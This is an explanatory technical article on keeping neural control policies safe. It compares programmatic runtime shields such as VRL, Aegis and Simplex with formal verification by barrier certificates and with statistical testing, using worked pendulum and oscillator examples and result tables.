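# Programmatic shields, formal verification and exhaustive testing of neural policies: when each is practical

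## What a shield, a proof and a test each require

A neural policy, or neural controller, is a neural network that maps the observed state of a system to an action. Such networks steer experimental cars and stabilise drones, and they have controlled the plasma in fusion experiments. A training algorithm, usually reinforcement learning, adjusts the network's weights over many trial runs so that its actions earn a higher score. The trained network often outperforms hand-written control software, but no engineer can tell from several million weights what it will do in a state that never came up in training.

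Engineers can make a neural policy safer in three ways. They can guard it at runtime with a small program whose behaviour they have proved correct, prove properties of the network itself, or test it until they have ruled out failures or at least shown them to be rare. These methods give different guarantees and require different information at the start, such as the network's weights or the equations that describe the machine it controls.

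### A network that keeps a pole upright

The standard small example is a pole that balances on a pivot at its lower end, which Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, treat as a simplified Segway. Two numbers make up its state s: the angle η between the pole and the vertical, and the angular velocity ω at which that angle changes. A hundred times a second the network receives the pair (η, ω) and returns one number, the action a, which pushes the pole one way or the other. The physical system under control, here the pole with its motor, is the plant. Its equations give the rate of change f(s, a), and after a short time step t the next state is approximately

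s′ = s + f(s, a) × t.

The new state goes back into the network, which returns the next action. The policy and the plant running together this way form a closed loop.

A safety property specifies the states the loop must never enter. Zhu and colleagues let the pole start anywhere within 20 degrees of upright, moving at up to 20 degrees a second, and require that it never reach a tilt of 30 degrees or a speed of 30 degrees a second. A network trained with a looser limit of 90 degrees violated this property 41 times in 1,000 simulated runs.

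A statement about a single evaluation of the network, such as "whenever the pole leans right, the action pushes left", is an open-loop property. A network can satisfy it and still let the pole fall, because a push in the correct direction may be too weak, or so strong that the pole swings over to the other side.

### Three guarantees

A programmatic shield checks each action the policy proposes before it reaches the plant. The shield designed by Zhu and colleagues uses the plant's equations to compute the state that the action would lead to, then checks whether that state lies inside an invariant. The invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe one, and that the system never leaves while a simple backup controller is in charge. If the next state lies inside, the shield lets the network's action through. If not, it substitutes the backup controller's action,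 which for one version of the pendulum was given by the single formula a = −12.05η − 5.87ω. For a formula that short, a solver can prove the invariant by finding a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. If the current state is in the invariant, the next one is too, because either the shield has just checked it or the proof covers it. This argument assumes nothing about the network, so the guarantee covers only the shielded system, and the network is no safer without the shield than it was before.

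Formal verification checks the network itself. The symbolic method translates the system, the network and the required condition into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, as *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes for networks that serve as safety certificates. A successful proof covers every state in the formula's range, including states no tester would have thought of, and the network can then run without a guard. The proof's usefulness depends on the property in the formula. For example, a proof of an open-loop property doesn't establish what happens after the network's action changes the state of the plant. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that, in current systems, a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only once engineers have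 tied it to the requirements of the whole system. They add that direct verification scales badly to large models.

Testing doesn't require a theory of how the network works. The engineer runs the policy from many starting states and counts the failures. If the software rounds inputs to a grid, so that the network can receive only finitely many, running the network on all of them amounts to a proof of an open-loop property. Otherwise some states remain untested, and testing without a failure supports only the claim that failures are rarer than some rate.

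### How much a clean record shows

That rate is easy to work out. Let p be the probability that a single run ends in failure. If the runs are independent, the probability that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of coming about:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A larger p would make n trials without a failure less than 5% likely, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule, for any n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

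For n = 1,000, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.00299, and the short formula gives 0.003. A thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with a policy that fails about once in 334 runs. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean runs. For the pendulum, where each run is 5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds, that is nearly five years of simulated balancing, which is feasible on a fast computer but not in a test on a real machine.

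A small number of test runs can easily miss a policy's failures. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, ran eight neural policies without shields 1,000 times each. The best one, which controlled a platoon of four cars, failed 7 times. At that failure rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would see no failures about half the time.

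With shields made by Shi and colleagues' method, Aegis, all eight systems had no violations in 1,000 runs each. They report this as 100% safe, but the runs alone support only a failure rate below 0.3% per run for each system. This matters because Aegis proves only the backup controller safe and uses trial runs to set the threshold for switching to it, so the safety of the network and shield together rests partly on testing. The 0.3% bound also assumes that the test runs have the same plant and the same distribution of starting states as real use.

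### From Simplex to shields for learned policies

The idea of guarding an untrusted controller predates neural policies. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" described the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) summarised as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer has verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. The fast program may rearrange the list but not alter, add or delete an item. A checker then goes through the output once to see that it is in order. If the fast program returns a wrong answer or misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combination is therefore correct whatever code the fast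 program contains.

Control is harder, since there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha argues that it is enough to compute the state a command would lead to and reject the command if that state might lie outside the stability margin. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a second one based on the 747's control laws, which had over 25 years of use. The first controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second can handle. A duplicate of the sophisticated controller would give less protection because it would have the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes this weakness especially in learned components.

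*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI 2018) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. Its running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and every valve setting must last at least three seconds. A learning algorithm looks for the cheapest way to heat the water, and the shield prevents it from breaking these rules.

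The construction treats safety as a game between the controller, which picks the valve setting, and the environment, which picks any water level that the flow limits allow. A program starts with all the safe states and deletes those from which the environment can force a violation. Deleting states can leave others without a safe action, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits exactly the actions that keep the game inside it. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the result agrees with hand arithmetic. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second with no outflow would add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from 94.

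### Four kinds of access

None of this required looking inside the learning algorithm, so people often call shields black-box methods. But "access" can refer to four things. An engineer may be able to read the network's weights and structure (white-box access), or only to run the policy and see its outputs (black-box access). Separately, the engineer may have a model of the plant, meaning equations or a finite table that a solver can reason about, or only a simulator, which returns the next state for one state and action at a time. A solver can use a model to cover infinitely many states at once, which is impossible with a simulator alone.

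| Method | Network's weights | Queries to the policy | Model of the plant | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | No | Yes, at every step in service | Yes, given or inferred | Useful for building and tuning |
| Proof of an open-loop property | Yes | No | No | No |
| Proof about the closed loop | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Running every rounded input | No | Yes, for the whole grid | No | No |
| Testing the closed loop | No | Yes | No | Yes, or the real plant |

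A shield requires knowledge of the plant even when it treats the policy as a black box, because it has to establish what a proposed action could lead to, and the network's outputs contain no information about that. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require a finite model that covers everything the environment can do. If the real system behaves in a way the model excludes, their game counts this as a win for the controller, which in practice means the guarantee no longer applies. Later work has loosened this requirement without dropping it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves shields sound when the engineer knows only a set that contains the plant's transition probabilities.

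Aegis needs a model of the plant, but it builds one from data instead of starting with the plant's equations. It changes the state and the action by tiny amounts, records how the plant responds, and fits a linear model to the differences. This requires a plant or simulator that Aegis can probe around a chosen state, and the plant must be close to linear in the region that matters.

### What each method costs

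Papers report computing time at the design stage more readily than any other requirement. The water tank needs very little, but a finite model grows fast with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable into 100 steps gives 10,000 states for the pendulum, which has two variables, and 10^32 for a platoon of eight cars, which has 16. A coarser grid keeps the model small but makes the shield less permissive, so it more often overrides safe actions.

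The human work each method requires is harder to tabulate. For a shield, someone has to write down the tank's flow limits, define what counts as unsafe and choose a form for the backup controller. Zhu and colleagues concede that choosing the form may require domain knowledge. A proof about the closed loop requires most of the same modelling. Testing requires less modelling if a good simulator already exists, but a great deal otherwise.

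Once a system is in service, a shield has to check every action, whereas a finished proof or test adds nothing to the running time. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, these checks typically added a few percent. A shield can also make the system perform worse. Across the eight systems studied by Shi and colleagues, the networks took an average of 13.3 steps to settle into a steady state without shields and 23.6 with them, only slightly better than the 25.1 steps the shields' own controllers took alone.

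Changing a network's weights invalidates both a proof about the network and its test record. A backup controller's invariant still holds, because the proof of that invariant doesn't depend on the network, though a threshold tuned to the old network, as in Aegis, needs tuning again. This was an early attraction of Simplex, which, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), began as a way to try out new controllers and update them while the system was running. A change to the plant can undo all three kinds of assurance, but a shield may still be quick to replace. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole of a cart-and-pole system by 0.15 metres, computing a new shield took 239 seconds, compared with at least 1,500 seconds to train a network of the size they were using.

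### The claim about cost

Shi and colleagues write that synthesising a shield is "generally less expensive than performing formal verification or exhaustive testing of neural policies". They add that synthesis typically relies only on the policy's inputs and outputs, so a shield is often the only viable remedy when retraining costs too much or a vendor keeps the weights secret.

Their experiments compare Aegis with the earlier shields of Zhu and colleagues, but they do not test the claim about resources because they do not measure what a proof or an exhaustive test of the same eight networks would require. The argument about access is stronger, but it counts against proofs more than against tests, which also need only inputs and outputs. Unlike a test, a shield corrects a bad action as well as revealing it, provided that somebody knows the plant well enough to build one. Whether a shield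 also takes fewer resources depends on how large the network is, how well engineers understand the machine and how strong a guarantee they need. These differ widely between a pendulum, an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, a drug pump, a car in traffic and a language-model agent.

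## A verified program guarding a neural controller: the 2019 experiments

Zhu and colleagues built the shields that Aegis was later designed to improve on, and timed each stage of the work on 15 control systems. They conjectured that a safety proof is easier to find for a short program than for a neural network. Their method therefore fits a formula to the network's behaviour, proves that the formula alone would keep the plant safe, and holds the formula and its proof in reserve while the network is in control. Later papers call the method VRL, after the "verifiable reinforcement learning" in the title of the 2019 paper.

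### Copying the network into a formula

The engineer first chooses the form of the program, called a sketch. In the experiments the action is always a weighted sum of the state variables. For the pendulum this gives a = θ₁η + θ₂ω, so only the two weights are unknown.

A random search finds them, starting from zero. In each round it draws a random direction δ and tries two slightly different programs, one with weights θ + νδ and the other with θ − νδ, where ν is a small number. Each program drives the simulated plant for a while. At every safe state on the way, its score drops by the distance between its own action and the action the network would have taken there. An unsafe state incurs a large fixed penalty. If the two scores are d₊ and d₋, the update is

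θ ← θ + α × [(d₊ − d₋)/ν] × δ,

where α sets the step size. The weights move towards whichever program scored better, and the search repeats until they stop changing. All this uses the network's outputs and never its weights, which is why Zhu and colleagues call the network an oracle.

A linear formula can't reproduce everything a network does. The paper cites a robot that learned to stand up under linear control but never learned to walk efficiently. This is acceptable for a backup controller, which only has to be safe. The formula still imitates the network because, if the two act alike, the formula's safe region should include most of the states the network visits, and the shield should seldom have to step in.

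### Three conditions on a polynomial

The next step is to prove that the plant stays safe when the formula controls it. For this the method looks for a barrier certificate, a function E of the state that meets three conditions:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s;
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s;
- E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 for every step from a state s to the next state s′ under the program.

Every run begins in a state s where E(s) ≤ 0, and no step can increase E, so E never becomes positive. Since E is positive in every unsafe state, no run can reach one. The set of states where E(s) ≤ 0 is the invariant.

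E has to be a polynomial, and the engineer sets its highest degree. With a limit of 4, the pendulum's certificate has 15 possible terms, from the constant up to η⁴ and ω⁴, and the solver has to find a coefficient for each.

Each condition applies to infinitely many states, so a computer can't check them one at a time. Sum-of-squares programming avoids the problem. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative: for example, 2x² − 2xy + y² is the same as x² + (x − y)². Now suppose that g is a polynomial that is non-negative on the starting states, and that a solver manages to write

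−E(s) = q(s) + σ(s) × g(s),

where q and σ are both sums of squares. The right-hand side can't be negative on the starting states, so E can't be positive there. Similar equations handle the other two conditions. The unknown coefficients of E enter all of them linearly, which makes the search a convex optimisation problem, a type that standard solvers handle well.

If the solver finds no certificate, its result doesn't show whether the program is unsafe or is safe but needs a certificate of higher degree.

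### Splitting the starting states

When no single linear formula has a certificate that covers all the starting states, as is often the case, Zhu and colleagues build the program in pieces. Their algorithm picks a starting state that no invariant covers yet and draws a box around it, at first as wide as the whole starting set. It looks for a formula and a certificate for the starting states inside the box, halving the box after each failure. Once it succeeds, it stores the formula with its invariant and moves on to another uncovered state. It stops when a logic solver confirms that the invariants together contain every starting state.

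This is a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which each failed proof guides the next search. A counterexample is a starting state that hasn't been proved safe, though it may be safe. The procedure might also never finish. If the box keeps shrinking, the authors suspect that either the network is unsafe from that starting state or the sketch is too simple, but their pseudocode has no stopping condition for this case.

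They illustrate the loop with the Duffing oscillator, a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Its position x and velocity y change according to

ẋ = y
ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a.

The weight starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and neither may ever leave the range from −5 to 5. The first formula the loop could verify was P₁ = 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant left out some starting states, including (2.249, 2), and a search around that point produced P₂ = 0.88x − 2.34y. Both formulas work mainly as brakes, since the negative multiple of y adds to the friction already in the plant. The certificate for P₂ is

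E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619.

At the corner (2.5, 2) of the starting box, E₂ is −6.6, so P₂'s invariant just contains that corner. At (−2.5, 2), E₂ is +104.5, so the proof for P₂ doesn't apply there. P₁'s invariant covers both left-hand corners but neither of the right-hand corners, so the oscillator needs both formulas.

The finished program applies P₁ wherever P₁'s invariant holds, and P₂ where only P₂'s invariant holds. Each program keeps the system inside its own invariant, so the union of the two invariants is an invariant of the combined program, even if the system crosses from one into the other.

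### Checking one step ahead

When there is more than one invariant, the shield allows an action if the predicted state lies in any of them. Suppose the oscillator is at (2.5, 2), one step lasts 0.01 seconds and the network proposes a = 20. The equations predict (2.52, 2.007), where E₂ is +9.4. This state is also outside P₁'s invariant, so the shield rejects the action. It substitutes 0.88 × 2.5 − 2.34 × 2 = −2.48, which leads to (2.52, 1.782), where E₂ is −25.9.

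An action of 13 would have passed, because it leads to (2.52, 1.937), where E₂ is −2.0. The shield lets the network take any action that keeps the system inside the proven region, even one very different from the backup formula's.

### What the proof assumes

The check and the proof use the same equations for the plant, so an error in the equations undermines both. Zhu and colleagues derive the pendulum's equations from mechanics and suggest that engineers could infer unknown equations from experiments. Goodall and Belardinelli pursue that idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), using a statistical model learned from data.

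The equations also describe continuous motion, while the proof works in discrete steps. It uses Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. For the oscillator at (2.5, 2) with P₂ in control, the velocity is falling at about 21.8 units a second, and Euler's method leaves this out when it updates the position. The resulting error is small, roughly ½ × 21.8 × 0.01², or 0.001, but such errors grow with the step length and the curvature of the motion. The authors warn in a footnote that Euler's method can be a poor approximation for highly nonlinear plants. The proof also doesn't cover what happens between steps.

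Sum-of-squares programming requires polynomials, but a pendulum's equation contains a sine. The 2019 experiments therefore used Taylor expansions in place of non-polynomial functions. The first two terms for the sine, η − η³/6, are accurate to within 0.1% at 30 degrees but 7.5% too low at 90 degrees. A proof about the polynomial is therefore better evidence about the real pendulum when the angle is limited to 30 degrees than when it is limited to 90. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, by Anderson, Verma and colleagues, encloses each such function between straight-line upper and lower bounds, so that the proof covers the approximation error too.

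Zhu and colleagues account for disturbances such as wind by adding a bounded term d to the plant's rate of change, and the step condition on E can then cover every value of d within the bounds. But the run-time check in their pseudocode predicts a single next state. If that prediction leaves out the disturbance, the check can allow an action that takes the system out of the invariant.

In the oscillator, for example, the action of 13 passed because the predicted velocity was 1.937. If a gust adds 2 to the velocity's rate of change, the velocity after one step is 1.957 and E₂ is +1.2, so the oscillator has left both invariants. It is still far from the unsafe region, and the next action may well bring it back. But the combined program specifies an action only for states inside an invariant, so the shield has no proven action to fall back on.

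The remedy is to check every state the action could lead to. Anderson and colleagues' monitor does this, allowing an action only if all of its worst-case outcomes lie inside the invariant. The shield in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021), a follow-up by two of the 2019 paper's four authors, does the same. A shield that checks this way must also reject actions that would be dangerous only in an unlucky gust.

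Even then, the disturbance bounds have to be right. Zhu and colleagues assume that an engineer can estimate them by fitting a normal distribution to observed disturbances, but a normal distribution has no upper limit, so disturbances will sometimes exceed any bound taken from it. A guarantee can weaken quickly as noise increases. Xiong and Jagannathan could fully verify a shield for a pendulum with noise of up to 0.015 per step, but at 0.0175 their lower bound on safety, averaged over the steps, fell to 0.97. At that noise level, the pendulum broke its limits 13 times during training with the shield and 1,890 times without it.

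### Results on fifteen systems

Zhu and colleagues trained a network for each of 15 simulated systems with between two and 18 state variables. They ran each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, or five million decisions per system. In seven systems, including a satellite, a DC motor and data-centre cooling, the network never broke the safety limits and the shield never replaced an action. The table covers the other eight.

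| System | State variables | Failures without shield | Network training | Shield synthesis | Added running time | Actions replaced | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 990 s | 67 s | 6.4% | 185 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 962 s | 1,107 s | 9.7% | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | 47 | 990 s | 998 s | 5.6% | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
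| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 990 s | 185 s | 4.7% | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 895 s | 183 s | 8.7% | 64 | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 1,160 s | 609 s | 3.2% | 8 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,165 s | 1,217 s | 6.1% | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 1,023 s | 618 s | 21.3% | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shields prevented all of these failures. This result is only partly independent of the proofs, because the simulations used the same equations to model the plants. The runs could have exposed a bug in the shields' code, but not an error in those equations.

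In most of these systems the shield rarely intervened. On the quadcopter, 182 runs failed without the shield, and the shield replaced 185 actions when it was used, so roughly one correction per failed run was enough. It intervened far more often on the oscillator (a different system from the Duffing example), where it overrode 1.9% of the network's decisions. The oscillator also had the highest overhead, because its certificate is a polynomial in 18 variables that the shield has to evaluate at every step.

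Synthesis took between 41 and 1,217 seconds across the 15 systems. For the pendulum, CartPole and the eight-car platoon, it took longer than training the network. The number of state variables only partly explains these times. The pendulum has only two, but its program needed three formulas, each with its own search and proof, and CartPole's program needed four. The eight-car platoon's program needed only one formula, but that formula had 16 variables.

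The last two columns of the table help in deciding whether to keep the network. The verified program is safe on its own, so an engineer who cared only about safety could discard the network and avoid the checks. CartPole would then take almost three times as long to settle. At the other extreme, the DC motor took 11.9 steps with the shielded network and 12.2 with the program alone, which is little reason to run a network with hundreds of neurons.

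### Choosing the degree of the certificate

The engineer's limit on the degree of E affects how long the proof takes, how often the shield intervenes and how much computation each check needs. Zhu and colleagues tested degrees 2, 4 and 8 on three systems, with a time limit of two hours.

For the pendulum and the self-driving car, the solver found no adequate invariant of degree 2 in the time allowed, but degrees 4 and 8 both worked. With two variables, a degree-2 invariant can be little more than an ellipse, which may not be able to contain all the starting states while excluding the unsafe ones. For the eight-car platoon, degree 2 took 173 seconds and degree 4 took 540, while degree 8 ran out of time. This is unsurprising, since a polynomial in 16 variables has up to 153 terms at degree 2, 4,845 at degree 4 and 735,471 at degree 8.

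A higher-degree invariant can have a more flexible boundary and so include more of the safe states. On the platoon, raising the degree from 2 to 4 reduced the number of replaced actions from 43,952 to 37,990. On the self-driving car, degree 4 is the better choice, because degree 8 led to only 4% fewer replaced actions than degree 4, while the added running time rose from 7% to 27%. The car's certificate has up to 70 terms at degree 4 and up to 495 at degree 8.

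The pendulum's shield replaced 40,542 actions in the degree-4 test but only 65 in the main experiment, though both used 1,000 runs. The authors don't explain the difference. The comparison between degrees is still informative, but neither count is a reliable guide to how often the method typically intervenes.

### When the plant changes

In four tests, Zhu and colleagues changed the controlled system but kept the old network. One was the CartPole with a longer pole, whose new shield took 239 seconds to build. In the other three, without new shields, the pendulum's network failed in 77 of 1,000 runs when the pendulum was 0.3 kg heavier and in 76 when it was 0.15 metres longer, and the self-driving car's network failed in 203 when there was an obstacle in its path. New shields for these three cases took 581, 483 and 392 seconds to build, respectively, and prevented all of these failures.

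The car's new shield overrode the network 108,320 times, or in 2.2% of its decisions. The network had not learned about the obstacle, so avoiding it depended on the shield. A shield can make an outdated network safe in this way, but the network may still perform poorly if it repeatedly chooses actions the shield forbids.

The tests also depend on someone having noticed and measured the change, because the equations in the new proof must include the new mass, length or obstacle position.

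### No timed comparison with direct proofs

Shi and colleagues cite the 2019 paper by Zhu and colleagues for their claim about how much computation verification takes, but that paper contains no measurements to support it. Zhu and colleagues write that they found leading neural-network verifiers "ineffective" for a controller that must stay safe indefinitely in a complex plant, but they don't report the tools' running times, the network sizes or the time horizons they tried. The verifiers may have been ineffective partly because many at the time could prove only open-loop properties. Tools for closed-loop systems have improved since.

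In *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed that barrier certificates can prove the neural controller itself safe. They approximate the network with a polynomial, bound the approximation error, and look for a certificate that holds for every controller within that bound of the polynomial. If the certificate doesn't cover all the starting states, they adjust it slightly, use it to retrain the network, and try again. The final controller needs no shield, and its safety proof covers unlimited time.

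On 12 systems with two to nine state variables, training and proof together took between 36 and 6,209 seconds. A system with 12 variables took 54,314 seconds, or about 15 hours. The two-variable systems each took under a minute, whereas in the 2019 experiments, training the pendulum's network took 962 seconds and building its shield took another 1,107.

The comparison is loose because the plants and computers were different, and the networks of Yang and colleagues had between 80 and 150 hidden neurons, while the smallest in the 2019 experiments had 440. Their method also requires retraining the network, so someone who has bought a finished controller and can't retrain it can't use the method. Still, the figures don't support the idea that a shield is always faster to compute for small plants and small networks. Computing time rises steeply with the number of variables in both approaches,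 because both depend on finding polynomial certificates.

### Scaling up, and what later authors criticised

Xiong and Jagannathan ran the 2019 tool on 20 linear systems with random noise, and it failed to find a verified controller within an hour for 13 of them. They attribute the failures to the barrier-certificate approach, which scales poorly on such systems.

Their replacement drops both the imitation and the certificates. It generates ten linear controllers with the linear–quadratic regulator, a standard control-engineering method that computes the controller that minimises a chosen cost. The controllers differ because the algorithm randomly varies the cost and the plant's parameters. It then looks for a schedule that switches between them every 100 steps. For each candidate, it computes the reachable set at every step, including the effect of noise, and checks that no set contains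 an unsafe state. Because the plant is linear, the algorithm can compute each reachable set from the previous one by matrix multiplication, which takes much less computation than sum-of-squares programming.

The method took an average of 0.8 seconds for a pendulum and 3.1 seconds for an eight-car platoon. The largest system it could verify within the one-hour limit had 896 state variables and took 2,963 seconds on average, though times varied widely between runs.

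The 896-variable system consists of 32 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, each with slightly different control strengths and safety limits. The copies don't affect one another, and the authors acknowledge that they could have verified each one separately. A real machine with 896 interacting variables could be much harder to verify. The guarantee is also narrower than in 2019. It covers a fixed number of steps, 500 or 1,000 in these experiments, and the method applies directly only to linear plants. For a nonlinear plant, an engineer would have to use a linear approximation and treat its error as noise.

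In a small experiment in the same paper, Xiong and Jagannathan trained one pendulum network with a reward for safety only and another with an additional reward for keeping the pendulum moving. They derived 50 linear programs from each network and tried to verify them with the 2019 tool. It verified 35 of the programs copied from the safety-only network and none of those copied from the other. A program that imitates a network also copies behavior the network learned for goals other than safety, which can make the program unsafe or at least hard to prove safe. Most networks in practical use are trained for such goals, so this is a serious limitation for a method that starts by copying a network.

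Anderson and colleagues object instead to using one fixed shield throughout training. A shield built in advance doesn't reflect what the network has since learned and may prevent it from trying better actions. Their system, Revel, updates the shield repeatedly during training. It did better than a fixed shield on four of ten tasks, and on two of them by a wide margin. They used their own version of a fixed shield for the comparison, so the result doesn't measure the 2019 tool directly. The updates also take a lot of time. On average, Revel spent 87% of its running time building shields.

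Shi and colleagues independently re-ran the experiments. They agreed that the 2019 shields keep the plant safe, but found that the polynomial checks use too much time and memory and that the shields override too many harmless actions.

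## Building a shield without the policy's weights or the plant's equations

Aegis replaces VRL's polynomial check with a comparison, at each step, between the network's action c and the action K that a simple linear controller would take. If the two differ by more than a fixed threshold λ, the shield uses K. For a quadcopter with attitude angle η and angular velocity ω, Shi and colleagues obtained K = −0.48η − 1.29ω and λ = 0.59. When η = 0.5 and ω = 0.2, K is −0.498, so the network may choose any action between −1.088 and 0.092.

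VRL's polynomial for the same quadcopter has 15 terms, which its shield evaluates at a predicted next state. Aegis's shield makes no predictions, so Aegis needs its estimated plant model only during design.

### Estimating the plant

Aegis's linear model gives the plant's rate of change near a chosen point as As + Bc, where s is the state, c is the action, and A and B are matrices of constants. Each constant is the difference between the plant's responses to raising and lowering one variable by a tiny amount ε, divided by 2ε. The pendulum has two state variables and one action, so six evaluations are enough.

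The Duffing oscillator from the previous section shows what such a model can leave out. Its velocity y changes at the rate −0.6y − x − x³ + a. Near x = 0 the cubic term is negligible, so a linear model estimated there gives −0.6y − x + a. At x = 2.5, where the weight may start, the spring contributes −18.1 but the linear model gives −2.5, so a proof based on that model would apply to a much softer spring.

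Shi and colleagues compared the real and estimated dynamics of their eight systems over 5,000 steps and found an average error of 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. The small error is reassuring for these systems, but they settle within a few dozen steps on average, so most of the comparison covers states near rest, where a linear model fits best.

The experiments also set ε to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A simulator can respond to a change that small, but sensor noise on a physical machine would hide it. Someone without a simulator would need larger changes, a way to average out the noise, and a machine they can safely put into each chosen state.

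### Making the linear controller safe

Aegis takes its first version of K from the linear–quadratic regulator. Consider a vehicle at distance x from the centre of its lane, with x′ = x + 0.1u, where u is the steering action. The regulator minimises the sum of Qx² + Ru² over all future steps, where Q sets the penalty for being off-centre and R the penalty for steering hard. The lowest possible cost from x has the form Px², and the best action is

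u = −kx, with k = 0.1P / (R + 0.01P).

P must make Px² equal to the cost of the current step plus the lowest possible cost from the next state onward. For Q = 10 and R = 9, this gives P = 100 and k = 1, so the vehicle follows x′ = 0.9x and covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. Lowering R to 1 reduces the penalty on steering and raises k to about 2.7. With several state variables, P and k become matrices, but the method is the same. The user must choose Q and R.

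This cost contains no safety limits, so the regulator's controller may cross one. Aegis tests for this by computing the maximal output admissible set, the set of all states from which the linear controller keeps the system within its limits forever. A state can be within the limits now and still be outside this set. For example, a pendulum at 29.9 degrees that is falling outwards at 29 degrees a second will pass the 30-degree limit within a hundredth of a second.

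The computation starts with every state within the limits. For each limit, a linear program finds the largest amount by which the next state could exceed it. If no limit can be exceeded, the set is complete. Otherwise, the algorithm removes the states that lead to a violation and looks another step ahead, until a further step removes nothing. Sometimes it never reaches that point and Aegis can't produce a shield, but this didn't happen in any of the eight systems.

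If the finished set contains every starting state, the controller is safe on the estimated model. The pendulum's first controller failed this test because the starting state of 20 degrees and 20 degrees a second lay outside the set. Aegis treats such states as counterexamples and runs the controller from each of them, trying slightly different weights and moving towards those that earn more reward. VRL would imitate the network at this stage, but Shi and colleagues point out that an unsafe network is a poor example to copy. Aegis's method requires the environment's reward function, which a vendor may not supply.

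The refinement may also search only along a single line through the space of controllers. The published pseudocode appears to change every weight by the same random amount, and in the pendulum example both weights fell by exactly 0.01081904. If the software works this way, it could miss a safe controller that requires one weight to rise and another to fall.

### Choosing the threshold

The network plays no part in the design until this stage. A small λ makes the shield override many harmless actions, while a large one lets dangerous actions through. Aegis looks for the λ with the lowest value of

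log(V + 1) − N/(I + 1),

where V is the number of safety violations, I the number of interventions, and N the number of interventions that prevented a violation.

Scoring each value of λ takes many simulated runs, so Aegis uses Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical curve to the scores so far, estimates the curve's uncertainty, and next tries the λ with the largest expected improvement.

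The formula can prefer a threshold that allows one violation over a threshold that allows none. With natural logarithms, a threshold with no violations and 20% necessary interventions scores about −0.20. A threshold with one violation and 95% necessary interventions scores 0.69 − 0.95 = −0.26, which counts as better. A threshold with two violations can never score better than one with none, because log 3 is greater than 1. An engineer could prevent this problem by rejecting every λ that produces a violation.

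### Comparison with VRL

VRL's and Aegis's shields both prevented every violation in the eight-system test, which used 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each system. The two methods differed in synthesis time and in how often their shields intervened.

| System | Failures without shield | Synthesis, VRL | Synthesis, Aegis | Interventions, VRL | Interventions, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 28 s | 14 s | 296 | 232 |
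| Pendulum, 1 m | 41 | 439 s | 85 s | 50 | 45 |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m | 166 | 676 s | 254 s | 211 | 120 |
| CartPole, smaller network | 47 | 395 s | 118 s | 1,941 | 1,133 |
| CartPole, larger network | 96 | 503 s | 222 s | 826 | 690 |
| Self-driving, 2 m limit | 35 | 281 s | 43 s | 147 | 127 |
| Self-driving, 1.5 m limit | 60 | 226 s | 46 s | 292 | 139 |
| 4-car platoon | 7 | 149 s | 117 s | 18 | 17 |
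| Average | 79 | 337 s | 112 s | 473 | 313 |

Aegis shields were faster to build in every case. They also added less running time, 1.28 seconds on average against 2.76, and used 0.85 MB of memory against 3.34 MB. The memory difference would matter most on a small embedded processor.

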